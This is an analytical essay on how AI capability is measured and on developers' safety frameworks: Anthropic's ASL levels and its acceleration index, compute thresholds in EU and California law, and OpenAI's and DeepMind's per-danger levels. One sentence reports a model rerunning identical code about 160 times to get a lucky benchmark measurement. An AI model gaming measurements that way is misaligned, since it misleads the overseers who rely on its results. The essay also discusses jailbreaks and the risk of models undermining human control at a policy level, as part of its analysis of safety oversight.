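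They also imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains it on all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports place conflicting demands on the robot. The example shows that breadth doesn't logically require a single hidden ability. But they assume that the sports conflict. Whether tasks conflict for AI models is an empirical question, and the positive correlations between benchmarks suggest that they mostly don't.

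Their more practical argument comes from learning theory. If a model learns from *n* tasks instead of one, the bound on the gap between its measured error and its true error shrinks by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the bound is about a tenth as large. Testing a model on many tasks is therefore a sound way to judge how it will do on others from the same range.

That condition allows ADeLe's reply, which is the best one. An average over many tasks can't predict which particular questions a model will get right, and it changes when the mix of tasks changes, as with Llama 3.1 405B. Rating the demands of each question helps with predicting particular answers, and ability estimates that account for difficulty avoid the dependence on the mix of tasks. A hidden ability can be useful for prediction even if it isn't a real thing inside the model.

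Dhar and colleagues partly anticipate this by supplementing the average with Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. But to use this measure, they must rank all tasks in a single order of difficulty. If logic tasks are easier than factual tasks for small reasoning models but harder for large ordinary models, no single order is right for both.

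## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels: from grading models to grading safeguards

A developer that wants stronger precautions for more dangerous models can assess each danger separately or give the whole model one grade. In 2023, Anthropic chose to give each Claude model a single grade. A year later it applied the grades to safeguards instead of models, and by 2026 it had stopped using the grades to plan for future models.

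### One grade for the whole model

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. It covered only catastrophes, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level kept the precautions of the level below and added more.

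| Level | What the model can do | Protection against theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapon information that search engines don't, but too unreliably to be useful | Stops opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or succeeds on half of a set of self-replication tasks | Stops most non-state attackers and makes theft expensive for states |
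| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model needed only one of the two dangerous abilities to reach ASL-3. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but couldn't act on its own would get the same grade as one that could copy itself to new computers but was weak in biology. The grade therefore reflected how serious a model's worst danger was without identifying that danger.

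The grade described what a model could do without its safety training, because a thief could probably remove that training for less than 1% of the original training cost. It also depended on the outside world, so an ASL-3 model might drop to ASL-2 if defences against biological attacks improved. The label had two meanings from the start. Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of precautions, as a biosafety level does, and that calling a model "ASL-3" was a convenient shorthand.

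Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its precautions fell behind its models' abilities, which Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and so on up the scale. This was harder than in biosafety, where the most dangerous organisms already exist. Anthropic put quite different dangers on one level, guessing early on that an ASL-4 model would do at least one of the following: become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, survive and spread on its own in the real world, or greatly speed up a malicious AI programme.

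The testing schedule relied on a single scale too. Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power adjusted for better training methods, and aimed for tests that would give warning with a sixfold margin in effective compute. That margin works only for dangers that grow predictably with effective compute. In a review of the first year in the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) reported that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the margin and that it couldn't confidently predict margins with its techniques. The second version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure.

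### From models to safeguards

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, narrowed the term ASL to mean only a set of safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Anthropic also divided each level into a Deployment Standard, which protects against misuse, and a Security Standard, which protects against theft of the model's weights (its parameters).

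The two standards no longer had to rise together. If a model could significantly help people who have basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it needed both ASL-3 standards. If it could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it needed at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. A model could therefore have ASL-3 protection against theft but only ASL-2 protection against misuse. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this let the company target safeguards at specific capabilities rather than "broad model categories".

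Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed them as a danger to keep assessing, since it wasn't clear where a threshold should be or how much the same skills would help defenders. It also left out persuasion, which it considered too poorly understood.

In 2023, a model that succeeded on half of the self-replication tasks would have been placed at ASL-3 even if it was no help with weapons. A year later, Anthropic decided that this level of ability did not require ASL-3 safeguards and that passing the tests should only prompt further investigation. This change is probably the best evidence in the policy's own history against giving a whole model a single grade, because one of the two dangers that had shared a level turned out to need much less protection than the other.

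In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before training models at the level below. It promised instead to review the whole list of capability thresholds whenever it adopted stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that the thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It had just added a second threshold for weapons and split the one for AI research in two.

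The correlations between benchmarks suggest how often a shared level would be wrong. Suppose that skill in biology and skill in hacking correlate at 0.8 across models, about as closely as the benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and that one model in ten passes the danger threshold for each. If both skills follow a normal distribution, about 56% of the models that pass one threshold also pass the other, compared with 10% if the skills were unrelated. A general factor therefore makes a single grade much better than a guess, but the grade would still be wrong about the second danger for nearly half of the models that reached the level because of the first.

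### What ASL-3 meant for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. It had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it could not yet rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

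According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed the safeguards. It adopted them as a precaution, partly so that it could test and improve them before they became necessary, and said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. So the label partly reflected the state of the evidence, and two equally capable models could get different labels if the tests of one were more conclusive.

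The new protections against misuse were narrow. They consisted mainly of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a small range of weapons-related content. The protections were aimed at long, step-by-step help with making weapons and at universal jailbreaks, techniques that repeatedly get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the protections did not address dangers unrelated to these weapons or prevent users from getting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

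The security protections were broader, because they make theft harder whatever the thief wants the model for. They included more than 100 controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, copying them would take more than two days, giving the company time to notice.

Someone who knew only that Opus 4 was an "ASL-3 model" could easily have misjudged its other dangers. The label didn't mean that Anthropic had added protection against users who wanted help with cyberattacks. It also didn't indicate whether Opus 4 was good at hacking, because hacking had no threshold. The label also looked like a measure of general capability, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a generally weaker model, at the same time with ASL-2 safeguards.

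The requirements for a level could also change while its number stayed the same. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse requires many people to have access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. That argument is reasonable for weapons, but it would be much weaker for a danger that a single thief could cause with a stolen model.

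### What the levels are still used for

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. For future models, version 3.0 replaced levels with a requirement to argue convincingly that the risk is low. In 2023, for example, the ASL-3 measures included keeping a record of a model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Under version 3.0, a developer whose model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can choose its own safeguards and evidence.

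Anthropic objected to levels because it considered fixed lists of controls for models that don't exist yet "overly rigid". It conceded that under the new approach, developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It thought the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December. This version keeps the term "ASL" only for safeguards that the company already applies to existing models, which in practice mostly means ASL-3. The policy has four thresholds. Anthropic names its ASL-3 protections as the minimum for two of them, known and novel chemical or biological weapons, and applies the protections to a wider range of uses for novel weapons. The other two thresholds, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research,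 have no ASL.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's June 2026 releases show why a model's capability and the risk of a deployment need separate labels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes two products that use the same model. Fable 5 is available to everyone, but the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. Mythos 5 goes, without the cybersecurity restriction, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biology researchers.

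| Version | Users | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted defenders and infrastructure providers | Off | On |
| Biology programme | Selected life science researchers | On | Off |

A single capability score can't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. More than 95% of Fable sessions involve no switch to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable performs essentially as well as Mythos. The two should therefore score nearly the same on an index of general benchmarks like Epoch AI's. They differ greatly on cyberattack tests, where Fable 5 made no progress with its classifiers set to block requests. Its low score there measures how well the safeguards work, not the underlying model's skill.

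Those tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards. Separately, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing. The risk from Fable 5 therefore depends on how often people will get around its safeguards, as well as on what the model can do.

Risk also depends on who has access. Suppose 10 million people use a guarded model, one in a million wants to cause a disaster, and each of those ten people has a 1% chance of defeating the safeguards. On average, 0.1 of them will gain full access. Now suppose 1,000 vetted people use the unguarded version and one in 10,000 has bad intentions. The average is again 0.1. With these invented numbers, the two versions are equally risky. Better vetting would make the unguarded one safer, and a published jailbreak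 would make the guarded one much more dangerous.

The classifiers are separate from the model, so someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have the same unguarded model as someone who stole those of Mythos 5. Protection against theft must therefore match what the underlying model can do, while protection against misuse must match each version and its users. The two standards in version 2.0 allow these protections to differ, which a single grade for the model does not.

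Anthropic has kept the arrangement. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the general release of Fable 5.1, with Mythos 5.1 again limited to vetted partners. For some purposes, Anthropic still classifies whole models. It calls its most capable models "Mythos-class" and keeps records of all their traffic for 30 days, much as it promised in 2023 for ASL-3 models. Grading the whole model makes sense here because the records help detect many kinds of misuse, including new ones.

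Separate thresholds also have a weakness, because they cover only the dangers on the list. Cybersecurity was a main reason Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, but none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy concerns cyberattacks, so they did not require it to act on that danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that version 3.0 removed the policy's earlier references to cyberattacks.

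### The case for fixed levels

Fixed levels make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late. An outsider with the dates could check that, but would find it much harder to judge whether an argument for safety is strong enough. Still, the missed deadline did not show that the delay mattered. Anthropic thought the delay had produced better tests, and it responded by extending the interval from three months to six.

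Levels also help companies plan ahead. Anthropic spent considerable effort preparing for ASL-3, and the safeguards were ready when it became unsure about Opus 4. Version 3.4 still counts this kind of pressure to prepare among the policy's past successes. But Anthropic had described ASL-3 in some detail, while Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the standards for ASL-4. Anthropic's promise to define the tests in advance might have forced it to do more of this work, but it dropped the promise less than two months before it first used ASL-3.

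Shared safety levels would let outsiders compare companies quickly, but only if each level required the same things at every company. This advantage is mostly hypothetical. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but even Anthropic changed what ASL-3 required between versions of its own framework. Comparing companies on each danger separately takes longer, but it would show whether one had strong protections against weapons misuse and weak ones against theft.

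### Accountability after version 3.0

Version 3.0 also removed the commitment to pause, and critics have objected to this more than to the loss of the levels. Williams and Freund argue that a company that releases a model without adequate safeguards damages its reputation more if it had promised to pause. They think a company that instead acknowledged high risk in a report and justified the release would not face the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic now sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Another critic made a similar complaint earlier, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

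Anthropic replies that one company can't make AI safe by stopping alone. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argues that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

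These arguments count against one company making burdensome automatic commitments, whether or not it uses levels. Version 2.0 had already replaced whole-model grades with specific thresholds while keeping the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could have given up fixed levels for future models and kept that commitment. But the commitment was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote in version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

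In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a detailed risk report every three to six months. Some of the goals are quite specific. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed in October, almost three months early, but Anthropic itself compared the results and decided that it had succeeded.

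Williams and Freund were mostly negative about version 3.0 at first but grew more positive, because they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to promises it won't keep. Outside scrutiny has also increased since they wrote. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

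Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes hold back models even when no fixed level requires it. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development in an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Williams and Freund had argued that the company's own reasoning called for stronger efforts of this kind. The pause is voluntary for now, and without a fixed list of safeguards for the next models, outsiders have little to check those models against when Anthropic decides to resume releases.

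## Safety triggers that rest on one number

Most thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concern a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. The threshold for automated research also depends on how fast AI is improving overall, which Anthropic tracks with a single capability index. The European Union and California also rely largely on one number, the amount of computation used to train a model, to decide whether its developer has extra safety duties.

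### The threshold for automated research

If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could speed up the development of the next. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. In the second, progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" doubles, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

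Doubling means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year. If capability scores rise with the logarithm of compute, as Ruan and colleagues found within model families, 81-fold growth adds twice as many points as ninefold growth, so the line of scores over time should be twice as steep.

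If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to get an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and withholds important information from the public. It would also delay development if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks.

### From hundreds of benchmarks to one ratio

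Anthropic introduced its index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in April 2026 in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the report on the model's tests that Anthropic published with the release. The AECI applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's internal ones. Only a few models and benchmarks link Epoch's scores to Anthropic's, so an AECI value isn't directly comparable to a public ECI value.

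To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes four steps:

1. It keeps only the highest-scoring setting of each Claude model, such as the one with the most reasoning effort.
2. It drops every model that doesn't improve on the best earlier one.
3. It picks a break point and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it.
4. It divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that progress had doubled.

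Anthropic repeats the last two steps with three break points, one for each of the three models before the newest. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

A simplified calculation shows why the range is so wide. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading models improved by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. This put it about five months ahead of schedule. If the later line starts on the old trend *t* years before Mythos Preview and ends at Mythos Preview's score, then

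slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × t)

The ratio is 3.6 if the later line starts two months earlier, 1.9 if it starts six months earlier, and 1.4 if it starts a year earlier. So the same jump counts as more than a doubling only if the later line covers less than about five months.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, and Anthropic called it the greatest source of uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few helped determine its score. When Anthropic varied the data and methods, the line still bent upward, but by very different amounts.

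The published error margins probably understate this uncertainty. Anthropic gets them by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These recalculations share most of their data, so their results differ less than results from fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, this method gives a margin about half as wide as the standard error formula would.

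A ratio of slopes also depends on how the scale is spaced, and benchmark scores give little basis for choosing that spacing. A formula that stretches the upper end of the scale can make steady progress look like acceleration.

### Mythos Preview and its successors

The table shows how Anthropic's models compared with the trend before Mythos Preview. Anthropic recalculates the whole index when it adds models, so values shift slightly between system cards.

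| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | About 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | – | About 1 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | On the trend |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | About as far above as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | Above, much like Mythos 5 |

The scores for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are based on only 11 benchmarks. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview at 158.3 on the same 11. Mythos 5 has results on 67 benchmarks and Opus 5 on 40.

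Some outsiders saw the jump as a warning. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic seemed to have made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether a faster trend had begun. Readers objected that Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was back near the old trend. That is some evidence against a general speed-up, but Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in development for Mythos Preview to help much with it. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic's second step removes any model that scores below an earlier one.

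Mythos 5, from June 2026, is a better test. It came about two months after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 puts it 2.4 points above the highest score for any version of Mythos Preview. The old rate of 13.6 points a year would add 2.3 points in two months, so the best explanation is a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. If each new model had benefited from faster research, the distance from the old trend should have kept growing.

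In July, Opus 5 scored 0.8 points higher than Mythos 5, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation even though it had the highest score so far. Including it would probably have changed the slope little, because a gain of 0.8 points in that time is no faster than the old trend. But Opus 5 was the first model in the Opus line to score above the trend, and Anthropic said the evidence was not yet conclusive.

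### Why Anthropic ruled out the threshold

For Mythos Preview, two of the three conditions for the second case were uncertain. The slope ratio was above 2 for at least one break point, and nobody could know whether the trend would continue. The decision therefore depended mainly on whether AI had caused the acceleration, which the index can't show.

Anthropic interviewed the people who made the improvements and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details would reveal confidential research. External reviewers received more information, but most readers have to trust the company's account.

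Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than working without AI. The answers varied widely and averaged about fourfold. Anthropic argued that overall progress rises much less than productivity, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much computing power limits research.

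Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because, after using it extensively, the company judged that it was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools and instructions. In one case, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

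Automated tests were little help in making this judgement. Recent models exceed the highest human standard on almost all of Anthropic's research tasks, so Anthropic can no longer use the tasks to show that a model falls short. METR had a similar problem with Mythos 5. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities even with its hardest tasks. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, makes the final qualitative judgement about Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic admits that the basis for this judgement is hard to explain to outsiders.

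Later system cards report the same conclusion. In June, Anthropic said that AI assistance was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress, and in July it said only "short". The change in wording may mean nothing, but both statements depend on internal measures that Anthropic publishes only in part.

The method also has a delay, because a new model's score reflects the help that its developers got from earlier models. If Mythos Preview had sped up research, the effect would have appeared only in its successors' scores. An index can therefore confirm that research has accelerated, but only after the first model with this effect is in use.

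### Two changes of wording

Anthropic has changed the definition of the acceleration case twice in 2026. In February, version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic said in April that this could mean either twice as much progress in AI capabilities or twice as much output per researcher, and clarified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities. If it had meant output per researcher, the fourfold productivity estimate for Mythos Preview could have put that model over the threshold the same month.

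The April wording compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. In July, Anthropic added a second comparison, with the fastest rate it had observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Progress must now be at least double both rates.

Suppose progress has been running at 14 points a year and would fall to 7 without AI, perhaps because computing power is harder to obtain, but AI keeps it at 14. Under the April wording, 14 is double the expected rate, which is fast enough to meet the threshold. Under the July wording, progress would have to reach 28. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at the same pace.

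The change makes part of the test easier to check, since Anthropic can measure past progress but can only estimate what would have happened without AI. It also makes the threshold harder to reach. In the example, half of all progress would depend on AI, yet the second case would not apply. The first might not apply either, because it requires models that can replace the whole research staff.

### What a bend in the line can hide

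Epoch AI's public index shows why the choice of baseline matters. The best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, whose developers had found a better way to train them. Measured against the earlier rate, progress from a human discovery could have looked much like the acceleration that Anthropic wants to detect.

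The speed-up may also have been narrower than it appears from the index. The new training targeted mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch's benchmarks probably lean towards those areas, so Ho and colleagues caution that the speed-up may not extend to tasks the benchmarks cover poorly.

The mix of benchmarks in an index can change how much progress appears to speed up, even when the models are the same. Suppose progress in coding and mathematics triples from 14 points a year to 42, while progress in everything else stays at 14. If coding and mathematics make up half of the index, its annual rise doubles to 28 points. If they make up a quarter, its annual rise is 21 points, only 1.5 times what it was.

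Almost any set of benchmarks will favour this kind of uneven progress, because a good benchmark needs answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models with the same kind of checking. Before the release of Mythos Preview, outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. But the testers warned that the problem was unusually easy to verify, so it might suit AI better than most research does.

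A single index can also make the opposite error and miss a large gain in one skill. Suppose that 5 of 200 equally weighted benchmarks measure research skill, and a new model scores 30 points above trend on those five and exactly on trend on the rest. The index rises only 0.75 points above trend, far less than its margin of error. The index may also leave out some important skills. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview was weak at managing vague tasks that last a week and at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and few benchmarks test either skill.

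Anthropic thinks that a narrow skill strong enough to accelerate research dramatically would be obvious to the people using the model. That is plausible, and such a skill should eventually raise scores broadly by producing better models. But waiting for scores to rise would again mean noticing the acceleration late, and the alternative is to rely on staff judgement, which the index was supposed to supplement.

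Mythos 5 and Opus 5 show how different two models with almost the same AECI can be:

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | 161.3 | 162.1 |
| Speed-up of language model training, harder version | 8.4× | 14.2× |
| Error in forecasting a time series (lower is better) | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Complex compiler tests passed | 85.3% | 80.9% |
| Attempts that produced a full working attack on Firefox 147 | 88.4% | 52.4% |

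Opus 5 is better than Mythos 5 at one research task and worse at two others. The gap is larger in a long biological design project that Anthropic gave to Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 of its designs, ranked and checked. The early Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. These were only three runs, but they tested the sustained, open-ended work that matters most for automating research. The difference in attack skills continues with the next version of Mythos. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests.

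A separate index can show some of these differences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a cybersecurity index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. On the AECI, the general index, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. The comparison is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks and trends, but the AECI seems to have understated the model's jump in cybersecurity, the field that led Anthropic to restrict access to it.

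### Compute as a screen

Developers can estimate compute before training begins, whereas they can score a model on an index only once it is ready to test. This makes compute attractive for deciding which models to examine. Anthropic's second policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also once six months of improvements made after initial training had accumulated. The six-month rule covered gains that need little extra compute, such as those from better tools or fine-tuning.

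Anthropic therefore used effective compute to decide when to test a model and the test results to choose its safeguards. It could release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, regardless of how much compute had gone into it.

Lawmakers have set safety triggers at fixed amounts of training computation. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

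By the usual estimate of six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

It would be above the European line and below the Californian one.

The case for these rules is that they are cheap and clear. A small developer can tell from its own records that it is exempt, without paying for dangerous-capability tests. Compute also predicts general ability fairly well, at least among models of a similar kind and date. Since a false alarm leads mainly to extra testing and paperwork, a screen can be useful even if most of the models it flags are safe.

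Suppose the logarithm of training compute correlates at 0.7 with some dangerous skill, both follow a normal distribution, and one new model in 50 has enough of the skill to be dangerous. A screen that flags the top fifth of models by compute would catch about 87% of the dangerous ones, but only about 9% of the flagged models would be dangerous. That is reasonable if flagged models are then tested, but poor if they must all have the strongest safeguards, because most wouldn't need them and about 13% of the dangerous models would not get them.

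Fixed compute thresholds also become less accurate over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, so more models below the threshold will have abilities that lawmakers associated with models above it. And if developers triple their compute each year, a company that starts at 10²⁵ operations passes 10²⁶ in just over two years, and the threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models.

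A compute threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was among the strongest open models at the time. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵. A specialised biology model could fall even further below the threshold and still be dangerous in its field. The compute figure also doesn't reflect safeguards, which differ between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though the figure is the same for both.

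EU law has ways to correct both kinds of error. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations can argue that it does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, how autonomous the model is, what tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. The law presumes that a model has a wide reach if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can update the compute threshold as technology changes. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law each year from 2027.

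## Separate levels for separate dangers

A single number may be enough to decide which models to test, but it is less useful for choosing safeguards, because a safeguard against weapons misuse does little to prevent cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore give each model a separate level for each danger. Their policies assume that a model can be advanced in one dangerous field and not in another, and recent test results give a rough idea of how often that happens.

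### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open up new ones. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

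| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help with known severe threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that now limit large-scale attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal |
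| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace |

A model's three ratings can differ, and those of OpenAI's recent models do:

| Model | Released | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
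| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

The same risk level can rest on quite different evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company couldn't rule this out, though it had already paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High risk in biology as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

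Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The third version, from September 2025, has separate levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and development. It also has an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels to get a warning before a model reaches one. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach a Critical Capability Level in any field.

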